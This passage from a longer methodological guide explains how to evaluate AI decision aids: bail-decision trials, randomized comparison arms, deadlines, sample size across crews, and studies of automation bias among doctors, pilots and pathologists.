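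This method's scores are only as accurate as the simulator. In the Air Force's third sprint, the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so an infrared-guided weapon might score well in a replay even on a cloudy day. If the simulated enemy never adapts, predictable plans will look better than they are. And if the developers used the same simulator to tune their software, the software may have learned the simulator's quirks, which would inflate its score.

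These methods have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. An evaluator could reject any plan with a critical error, replay the rest in a simulator the developers have never used, and ask a blinded panel to rate whatever the simulator leaves out.

### When the decision hides the answer

The cruiser's commander in the Persian Gulf held his fire and saw the Iranian jets leave. If he had shot them down, nobody could have found out whether he needed to. A bank that refuses a loan has the same problem, because it never learns whether the customer would have repaid.

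The decision determines which right answers become known, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with American bail decisions, but notes that it is common well beyond criminal justice. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to demand a cash deposit, called bail. If the person stays in jail because they can't pay, nobody sees what they would have done if released. Past bail decisions therefore can't be marked right or wrong one by one, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls their labels indeterminate.

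Counting rearrests only among the people a judge released ignores those who were jailed unnecessarily. A judge who releases only the 10 safest people out of 100 may have no rearrests, while jailing dozens who would have caused no trouble.

### What randomizing the advice reveals

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around the problem for aids that advise a human decision-maker. It counts bail as the correct decision for someone who would commit a new crime if released, and release as correct for everyone else. Researchers can then observe misses, meaning released people who are arrested again, but not false alarms, meaning bail for people who would not have committed a new crime.

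Their solution is to decide at random, case by case, whether the judge sees the software's recommendation. These are invented results for 1,000 people in each group:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Released, new arrest | 150 | 130 |
| Bail | 250 | 260 |

The comparison takes four steps.

1. Because chance alone determined who went into which group, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows this number, so call it S.
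2. In each group, the judge released some of these S people and set bail for the others. The ones released are in the first row of the table. The others are the false alarms, so the number of false alarms is S − 600 without advice and S − 610 with it.
3. Subtracting one from the other removes S. The advice prevented 10 false alarms, whatever S is.
4. The misses are in the second row, and they fell by 20. The judge therefore made 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the advice.

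The total number of errors remains unknown. If S is 700, the judge made 250 errors without advice and 220 with it. If S is 800, the figures are 350 and 320. Either way, the judge made 30 fewer errors with advice, and an evaluator of the aid needs to know this difference.

The same method works with unequal weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues add the share of misses to the share of false alarms multiplied by a weight, and a lower total is better. This total is the share of cases that needed action minus the net benefit. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the unaided team had misses in 0.10 of cases and false alarms in 0.06, which gives 0.115 at a weight of 1/4, and 0.40 − 0.115 is the net benefit of 0.285. In a randomized trial, the share that needed action is about the same in both groups, so the two measures always favor the same one. (One line of the derivation in the journal has its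 sign reversed. An earlier version with the same title, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), has it right, and the final formula is correct in both.)

The method assumes that the advice affects the arrested person's behavior only through the judge's decision. This would be false if a judge told someone that a computer had rated them dangerous and this changed what they did. The method also assumes that the advice in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in others. If judges learn from the recommendations and apply what they learned to cases without them, the two groups become more alike and the advice looks less useful than it is. However, the researchers don't need to know everything the judge knew, which is an important advantage because judges react to things that no database records.

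### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is software that predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history and current charge, but not their race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The PSA is much simpler than a language model, but the evaluation method would be the same for both.

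The analysis covers 1,891 people arrested for the first time during the study, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. They used bail about equally often, in 25.6% of cases with the recommendation and 25.2% without it, so the advice mainly changed who received bail.

The changes had no statistically significant effect on misses, false alarms or total errors. The trial could have missed a modest improvement, because a rough calculation from the published counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way for total errors, before any statistical adjustment. Still, the error rates do not support treating the rise in agreement as a sign of better decisions.

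#### The software on its own

No group in the trial let the PSA decide alone, but its recommendation exists for every case. Only the cases where it disagreed with the judge affect the comparison. In the 943 cases where judges received no advice, they released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and those people's later behavior shows which was right. In another 89 cases, the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release, so nobody knows which was right. Counting all 89 in the PSA's favor, and then all 89 against it, gives a range about 19 points wide that must include the true difference in error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range using the other half of the trial and facts about each case.

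The study found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judges. It concludes that the PSA performs worse, but this depends on how heavily false alarms are weighted relative to misses. For new crimes, the judges were clearly better only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. In the 2024 version, the threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. It also made significantly more errors in total for non-white people, even though race is not one of its inputs.

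Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the PSA, also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges imposed it. It is much weaker than current models and had no other information about the case, so this result is little evidence of what a newer model with the full file could do.

Other research has been more favorable to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which following a machine-learning algorithm's release recommendations reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. That algorithm differed from the PSA, and a simulation has to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither applies to algorithms in general.

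#### The full trial

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all the hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. It confirms that the advice moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new arrests were almost the same, at 28% with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

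Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly, since people with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that about 95% of those arrested would behave the same with or without bail, and that only about 5% would misbehave if released without bail but not if given bail.

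Their report also shows a possible weakness in the method's assumptions. Defense attorneys received the PSA too, so some may have told their clients what it recommended. This seems unlikely to have changed many people's behavior, but an evaluator who copies the design should check who else sees the advice.

### What makes a bail decision correct

The 5% estimate raises doubts about the scoring rule, which depends only on what a person would do if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. In this trial, about a quarter of people were arrested for a new crime. A judge who set bail for everyone who would reoffend after release would get a perfect score, even if most of those people would also have reoffended on bail.

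Statisticians had already argued about this when some of the same researchers published an earlier analysis of the trial, which sorted people by what they would do under each decision. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"* that the statistician Philip Dawid thought this sorting unnecessary, because a policymaker could compare decisions and outcomes with and without the advice. The researchers answer that if the advice led to harsher decisions and less crime, the comparison couldn't show how many of the harsher decisions were unnecessary. Other critics objected that the analysis relied on untestable assumptions, and some doubted whether results from one county would apply elsewhere.

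Dawid's comparison is enough for Dane County, where neither jail time nor crime changed. It is less satisfying when one rises and the other falls, because someone then has to decide how much jail is worth accepting to prevent a crime. Even so, a later paper from the same group gives his view some support. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring rule that accounts for what would have happened under the other decision. They note that with two decisions and two outcomes, any rule of this type is equivalent to one that values each observed combination of decision and outcome. The evaluator can then compare average scores without knowing what any individual would have done under the other decision. The equivalence no longer holds with more than two choices, such as release, low bail, high bail and jail.

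*Triage Score* divides people into four groups. Safe people would not reoffend under either decision, and hopeless cases (the paper's term) would reoffend under both. Preventable cases would reoffend only if released, and backlash cases only if given bail. The earlier framework treats preventable and hopeless cases alike, although bail stops a crime only in the preventable ones. This finer scoring requires the stronger assumption that the researchers have seen everything that influenced the judge.

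This assumption is more plausible in Utah, where the group ran a similar trial. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' descriptions of each arrest. Across 9,855 cases, the PSA was more lenient than the judges, whereas in Dane County it was stricter. Judges released 18.3% of people without bail when they hadn't seen the PSA's recommendation and 23.6% when they had.

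Whether that was an improvement depended on the weights. The more harm the researchers attributed to cash bail itself, the wider the range of other weights for which judges did better with the advice. For some combinations of weights, the data couldn't show which group had done better. Two courts could therefore reasonably disagree about keeping the software after the same trial if one considers unnecessary bail a minor inconvenience and the other a serious harm. A court that decides how much unnecessary bail matters before the trial will know how to interpret the result.

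## Setting up a fair comparison

A scoring rule measures how good a decision was. To find out how much the aid contributed, an evaluator has to compare groups that differ only in whether they had it. Otherwise, the effects of practice, easier problems or looser deadlines can be mistaken for the effect of the aid.

### Which groups to compare

Researchers call the groups in an experiment its arms. A full test of a decision aid has four: people working as they do now, people with the aid, the aid deciding alone, and people with a cheap alternative, such as a checklist or an extra crew member. Suppose these arms average 60, 69, 72 and 67 points out of 100. (The scores are invented.)

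| Comparison | What it shows | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People with the aid, against people alone | Whether the aid helps these people | +9 |
| People with the aid, against the aid alone | Whether the people add anything to the software | −3 |
| People with the aid, against people with a checklist | Whether the software is worth its extra cost | +2 |
| The aid alone, against people alone | Which of them decides better without the other | +12 |

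An evaluator who ran only the first two arms would correctly report a gain of nine points. But people would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation, and a checklist would have produced seven of the nine points.

The cheap alternative should be whatever the organization would otherwise spend the money on. In the airline diversion experiment, it was the plain table of airports.

The evaluator also has to compare the aid directly with the alternative, not only compare each with no AI. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 emergency doctors, surgeons and other trauma staff a limited time to decide whether each of twelve simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's data plus a recommendation than with no AI. The researchers detected no improvement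 with the summary alone, but they also detected no difference between the two displays. The study therefore doesn't show that adding the recommendation improved decisions, and the summary alone may be nearly as good.

### Whether the person adds anything

The aid alone is the arm that evaluators most often leave out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows why it matters. The same kind of participants used AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

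| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's accuracy on both tasks, by 14 points for reviews and 9 for birds. But people using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone at spotting fake reviews, while on birds they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Without the middle column, the reviews would look like the greater success. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who know a task better than the AI does are also better at telling when to overrule it.

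Their meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

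Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 451 experiments from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), so the average aided person did better than about 70% of unaided people. People with AI again did worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks that deficit to −0.20.

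Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so for the other 88% nobody can tell whether the people added anything. Those 54 may also be unusual, since researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks where they expect it to do well. Comparing a combination with the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck helps decide which score is better. But peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used weaker models than today's, and a stronger AI is harder for a combination to beat.

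If the aid performs best on its own, the organization can still keep people involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that having a person prevent a few disastrous errors may justify lower average performance, and the law may require a human decision. But the organization should know how much performance it is giving up. It could also divide the work differently. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

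Neither average can replace an evaluator's own test, because results varied widely between experiments. The teams also differed. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 papers on "human-AI teams" into five types. In one paper, a person and an AI decided whom to admit to a building, and in another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Either result may not apply to an air battle crew.

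### Separating practice from the aid

If every crew works first without the aid and then with it, as in the Air Force's first sprint, any improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the aid. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the crews, chosen at random, work with the aid first and then without it.

Suppose a crew scores 60 on its first run without help, the aid adds 5 points, and practice adds 6 points to the second run.

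| Order | Without the aid | With the aid | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid second | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| Aid first | 66 | 65 | −1 |
| Average of both | 63 | 68 | +5 |

Neither order gives the right answer alone, but the average does, because practice raises one difference by as much as it lowers the other.

Counterbalancing fails when something carries over from one condition but not from the other. If the aid teaches crews something that they remember afterwards and that is worth 2 points, the crews that had it first score 68 without it instead of 66, and the average effect falls from 5 to 4. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their 159 participants worked through four short shifts, alternately with and without on-screen timers. After one timed shift, people kept hurrying even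 without the timers, so the researchers had to run a second experiment in which 316 people each worked under only one condition.

Testing each crew in only one arm avoids carry-over but takes many more crews. A sensible compromise is to test each crew in every arm, counterbalance the order, and then check whether the first runs alone, which no earlier run could have affected, show an effect in the same direction.

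A crew also needs fresh problems of similar difficulty for each run. For example, in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. They divided the images into two sets with similar tumor content, staining problems and AI errors. Half the participants started with each set, and the order of the images varied systematically.

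All participants did the unaided round first and saw the same images again with AI two weeks later. The average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, but we can't tell how much of the drop came from practice. It was probably little, given how experienced the participants were. The researchers fixed the order because they wanted each person's own estimate before the AI could influence it. They could have kept this order and still measured practice by having a few participants do both rounds unaided.

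However carefully two sets of scenarios are matched, one will be harder. Swapping the sets between arms deals with this, so that half the crews use the aid on set A and the rest use it on set B. The arm that tests the aid alone needs no crew, so it can run on every scenario. That leaves at most three arms, which can be ordered in six ways, so six crews can take one order each.

### Setting the clock

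Whether an aid seems to help can depend on the deadline. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people act as members of a city council. They read seven documents about polluted water and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluting company's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some never.

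With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout averaged 3.5 points and people without it 2.75. With 30 minutes, those who began on their own tended to do better. Results from either deadline alone would have been misleading about the other.

Zhi and her colleagues chose the deadlines from trial runs, in which people without a time limit took 20 minutes on average. Evaluators of other aids could also time unaided crews first, then set one deadline short enough to clearly hurt their performance and another long enough that nobody has to hurry. A third deadline in between would show roughly where the aid starts to help.

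In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following written rules, which made each case a logic puzzle. The best medicine scored 1, a workable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The software alone averaged 0.70.

| | Without timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| People shown the AI's answer first | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gain from the aid rose from 0.11 to 0.23 under time pressure because unaided people did much worse. Under that pressure, aided people scored only 0.04 more than the software alone, so the software accounted for most of their performance. The participants were not experts, and the timers were only a prompt to hurry, since people could run over without losing the puzzle.

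In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown cut people off. The AI reduced their error by 3.1 percentage points with the countdown and 1.8 without it, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel pressure from the number of waiting cases, not from a clock on each one. An evaluator testing a crew that faces a queue should set a deadline for the whole queue and let the crew divide its time.

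#### Problems that nobody answered

A strict deadline leaves some problems unanswered. Suppose an unaided crew answers 6 of 10 problems, all correctly, while an aided crew answers all 10 and gets 8 right. The unaided crew scores higher if only answered problems count (100% to 80%), but lower if all ten count (60% to 80%).

Scoring an unanswered problem by what would happen if nobody decided is fairer than scoring it as zero. For example, if a supply ship would stay where it is, the problem gets the score for staying.

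Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) show in *Late but Valuable* that evaluators have to combine the timeliness and quality of answers problem by problem. They tested AI models without people, on simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject a laboratory sample. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample by default. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived in time by the average quality of all answers can misstate the gain. Suppose answers are worth 20 points more than the default on average, and half arrive in time. The product is 10 points per problem. But if the punctual answers were worth 5 points more than the default and the late ones 35, the system gained only 2.5 points per problem.

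When every answer is valid, the product is too high by

t × (1 − t) × (average gain of late answers − average gain of punctual answers)

where t is the share that arrives in time. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 points. The error disappears if every answer is punctual, or if late and punctual answers are worth the same on average. If the late ones are worth less, the product is too low instead.

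The problem turned up in practice. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model from Anthropic, made much better decisions when it reasoned before answering. With 2.1 seconds per decision, though, its late answers were worth about five times as much as its punctual ones, because it took longest over the cases where it had most to add. Reporting speed and quality separately suggested that reasoning did about as well as answering at once. In fact it delivered less than half as much value. (When the researchers repeated the test on 300 new cases, the overestimate appeared again, but not the ranking.)

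Crews are likely to follow the same pattern, since they also spend longest on hard problems, which are often the ones where the default is worst. An aid that only helps crews reach easy answers sooner could improve both average time and average quality while changing little that matters.

When the aid is tested alone, it should have the same deadline as the people and run on the equipment and under the workload it will have in service. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one server from 8 to 56, its total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79% to 1%.

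### How many crews

Decisions by the same crew resemble each other because they depend on the crew's skill, so a hundred decisions by one crew provide much less evidence than one decision each by a hundred crews.

The intra-crew correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between crews. If it is 0.2 and each crew makes m decisions, the number of decisions has to be divided by the design effect:

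design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2

Suppose 8 crews make 40 decisions each, 320 in all, and the intraclass correlation within crews is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 320 decisions provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

| Crews | Decisions per crew | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 320 | 36 |
| 8 | 80 | 640 | 38 |
| 16 | 40 | 640 | 73 |

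Doubling the number of crews doubles the effective number of independent decisions, but doubling the decisions each crew makes adds almost nothing. Eight crews could never provide the equivalent of more than 40 independent decisions, however long they worked.

Suppose 8 crews with an aid make 60% of their decisions correctly, and 8 other crews without it make 50% correctly. An analyst who treats all 640 decisions as independent would calculate a margin of error of about 8 points and conclude that the aid helped. But decisions by the same crew are correlated, and the correct margin is about 25 points, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm.

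The correlation has to be estimated from data, and it matters a great deal, since at 0.05 the 320 decisions would be equivalent to 108 independent ones. Evaluators should publish the correlation along with the number of crews so that others can plan experiments without guessing. The same reasoning applies outside crews. Rosbach and colleagues accounted for the similarity among each pathologist's 20 estimates, and Barazandeh and colleagues counted their server test as 12 separate sessions, not as thousands of requests.

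Having each crew work both with and without the aid reduces the margin of error much more than adding decisions does, because differences in skill between crews then cancel out. If the aid helped all crews equally, 8 crews making 40 decisions in each condition would have a margin of about 8 points instead of 25. In practice some crews gain more than others, and if the gain has a standard deviation of 10 points across crews, the margin is about 12.

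### Fixing the measure and the scorers

An experiment with a decision aid can produce dozens of measures. If the aid has no effect and an evaluator tests ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show an effect. The evaluator should therefore choose one primary measure before the first run and write it down where others can see it. For most aids, it should be the quality of the decision in force at the deadline, averaged over every problem, using the default where an answer is missing. The other measures can help explain the result, but shouldn't replace the primary measure if the result is disappointing.

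Zhi and colleagues registered their plan publicly in advance and scored the essays against an existing list of valid arguments. A language model did most of the marking, and one of the researchers marked 100 participants' essays as a check. The model's and the researcher's marks matched about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument. Barazandeh and colleagues planned several main tests in some of their studies, so they required stronger evidence from each.

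Selective reporting may have biased the evidence on AI decision aids in general. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. This could happen if small experiments with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, although there are other explanations. There was no clear sign of the same pattern when people using AI were compared with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

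The developers should have no part in choosing the scenarios or scoring the decisions, and they shouldn't see the scenarios beforehand. They should stop changing the software once the test begins, so that every crew tests the same product. They can reasonably train the crews, provided that the unaided arm gets as much practice with its own tools. During the test they should stay out of the room, because a developer sitting next to the operator, as in the Air Force's practice runs, provides help that the operator won't have in service.

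### The smallest test worth running

Teams that build prototypes quickly can still use most of these safeguards, which take only some planning, and can test the aid alone, which takes only computer time. The full design, with four arms and three deadlines, may be impractical for them because a sprint lasts a week or two, experienced crews are scarce, and the software will be different next month.

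A minimal version could look like this:

1. Someone outside the development team writes two sets of 20 problems and a scoring rule, and seals them.
2. The developers build the software with the help of whichever operators they like, and then freeze it.
3. Eight crews that have not worked with the developers each do two one-hour runs, with three minutes per problem. Four crews, chosen by lot, have the aid in the first run and four in the second. Within each four, two crews start with each set of problems.
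4. The software answers all 40 problems alone, under the same deadline.
5. Scorers who don't know which answers came from where apply the rule.

This takes 16 crew-hours, plus training. Under the same assumptions as before, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 20 percentage points in correct decisions. It would often miss a gain of 10 points, and with only four crews it could miss even a gain of 30.

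A small trial is less of a handicap than it seems, because developers of prototypes rarely promise small gains. In the Air Force's third sprint, the best tool's share of valid plans was 49 percentage points higher than people's. If crews using that tool came anywhere near its score, eight crews would be enough to detect the improvement. If they did not, the Air Force would learn that crews with the tool do much worse than the tool alone, which its comparison of software with people could not show.

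An organization that runs a sprint every few months can also repeat the same design and pool the results. Three rounds with eight new crews each would usually be enough to detect an average gain of about 10 points. The pooled figure would estimate the tools' average effect rather than the effect of any one tool, but that is useful to a service deciding whether to keep funding them.

The second deadline and the cheap alternative, a checklist, are the best things to leave out of the first trial. Comparing the aid with a checklist is useful only if the aid shows a gain. If it does, both belong in the next trial, before anyone buys the software in quantity.

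## Testing how people handle wrong advice

An aid can raise people's average score and still make them worse on the cases where it is wrong. If its advice is right nine times out of ten, the average mostly reflects those nine cases and barely shows the harm done in the tenth.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse. The published counts also make it possible to split the 736 decisions by whether the model was right:

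| | Decisions | Doctors alone | After seeing the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Model wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

When the model was wrong, the doctors' right answers fell from 48 to 31, so they would have done better without it. The bottom row is accurate, but it doesn't show how these doctors handle wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors among people using older automation in aviation and monitoring, and cites evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

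### Two measures of reliance

The rate at which people agree with an aid doesn't reveal automation bias, because someone may agree 90% of the time out of blind trust or because the aid is usually right. To separate these cases, Chanda and colleagues use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrected after right advice.
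- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person kept against wrong advice.

Ideally, people would correct all their wrong answers when the aid is right and keep all their right answers when it is wrong. Someone who always follows the aid scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so the two numbers have to be read together. The dermatologists corrected 110 of 171 wrong answers (64%) after right advice and kept 31 of 48 right answers (65%) after wrong advice. The second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%, because it is based on only 48 cases.

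The doctors lost 17 right answers by accepting bad advice but missed 61 by rejecting good advice, so telling them to be more skeptical might have made their average worse.

The doctors' reliance on the model varied greatly with how they judged its citations. When the model was wrong and the doctor judged that none of its sources supported its answer, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the doctor kept the right one in only 8 of 23. We can't tell how much the citations caused this difference, since a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

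The two measures leave out cases where the person and the aid agree from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid. But they also miss cases where both start out wrong. The dermatology study had 44 of these, and none ended with a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found little research on whether they are valid across different fields.

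Asking people for an answer first may also change how they use the advice, as seems to have happened with the British GPs who had already committed to a diagnosis. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) avoided this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as they talked. In the rest, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

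When the assistant's main suggestions were wrong, doctors who saw them gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see them. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the display, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The 55.8% figure alone would therefore overstate over-reliance. Any evaluator with an unaided group can make this comparison with little extra work by running the aid on that group's cases without showing its output.

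### Pilots, ice and a deadline

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran one of the best-known experiments on wrong advice under time pressure. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wing or tailplane, and the right response to one can be wrong for the other. A pilot often can't see the tailplane and has little time to work out where the ice is.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. One group of pilots had no aid, a second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and a third had a command display that showed what action to take. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

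Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of approaches. Pilots with an aid stalled in 18% when its information was right and 89% when it was wrong. With advice that is right 70% of the time, the average stall rate is about 39%, so the aids as tested caused more stalls than they prevented. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that pilots followed the wrong advice even though the aircraft movement they could feel contradicted it.

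Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in command and control. Eighteen people decided which targets to engage in a simulation, using aids that either organized the information or also supported the decision. Reliable aids made them faster. When the advice was wrong, they chose less accurately than without any aid, and Manzey and colleagues report that the loss was greatest when the aid named a single best choice. The study also tested two levels of reliability. At the higher level, a wrong decision aid reduced accuracy more than a wrong information aid, while at the lower level both kinds reduced accuracy.

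#### Information or a recommendation

These results favor aids that show information over aids that recommend an action. A person given a recommendation skips the step in which they might notice that something doesn't fit. Airline pilots were also less likely to follow a wrong aid when it gave them a table of airports.

In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, one aid gave a diagnosis, another also listed actions to take, and a third also carried out those actions if the student confirmed them. Automation bias was about as strong with all three.

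One explanation is that all three aids gave a diagnosis, which is a conclusion. The status display in the icing experiment also gave a diagnosis, and pilots who relied on a wrong one did worse than pilots who had no aid. The airport table instead gave pilots facts to compare. If this explanation is right, showing evidence protects people better than showing conclusions, even conclusions that don't tell people what to do.

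Bragg and colleagues suggest that command displays may be better when a pilot has to act at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and that status displays are better when a mistake would be very serious or there is more time. A near-stall is both urgent and dangerous, so this advice doesn't settle which display is better in the case they studied. An evaluator would have to compare the two displays under the time limits and error rates that crews will face.

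#### Why people follow wrong advice

In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, 21% and 75% of participants acted on a decision aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them hadn't checked it against the other available information. Few people who had checked everything made the mistake. People who had seen the aid fail in training were more likely to check.

In the life-support simulation, readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so Manzey and colleagues knew which ones each person had looked at. They could then distinguish between people who didn't check, people who checked but trusted the aid anyway, and people who looked at a contradictory reading without taking it in. A quicker way to check would help the first group but probably not the other two. Evaluators can get the same information by recording which screens a crew opens before it accepts a recommendation.

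#### Pathologists with ten seconds

The pathology experiment described earlier, in which 28 people estimated the share of tumor cells in an image, also measured automation bias. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share for a certain DNA test. They used a real AI whose accuracy varied from image to image, so its mistakes were natural.

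In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved to the AI's side of the 25% line, which decides whether a sample can go for testing. These moves corrected 29 mistakes but replaced 38 right answers with wrong ones, even though the AI reduced the average error in the estimates.

The number of right answers lost was the same with and without the ten-second countdown, 19 out of 280. The mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, chance could explain this difference.

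Participants also gave the AI more weight when rushed. Researchers calculate this weight by dividing how far a person moves towards the advice by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. In a version of this measure, the average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. They note that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

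The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 estimates. This rate can't be compared with the 35% of right answers that the dermatologists gave up, because the 560 include every case where the AI was right. A more accurate AI would lower the rate even if people were no more careful.

### Doctors given deliberate errors

Researchers can also put errors into the AI's advice themselves. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases.

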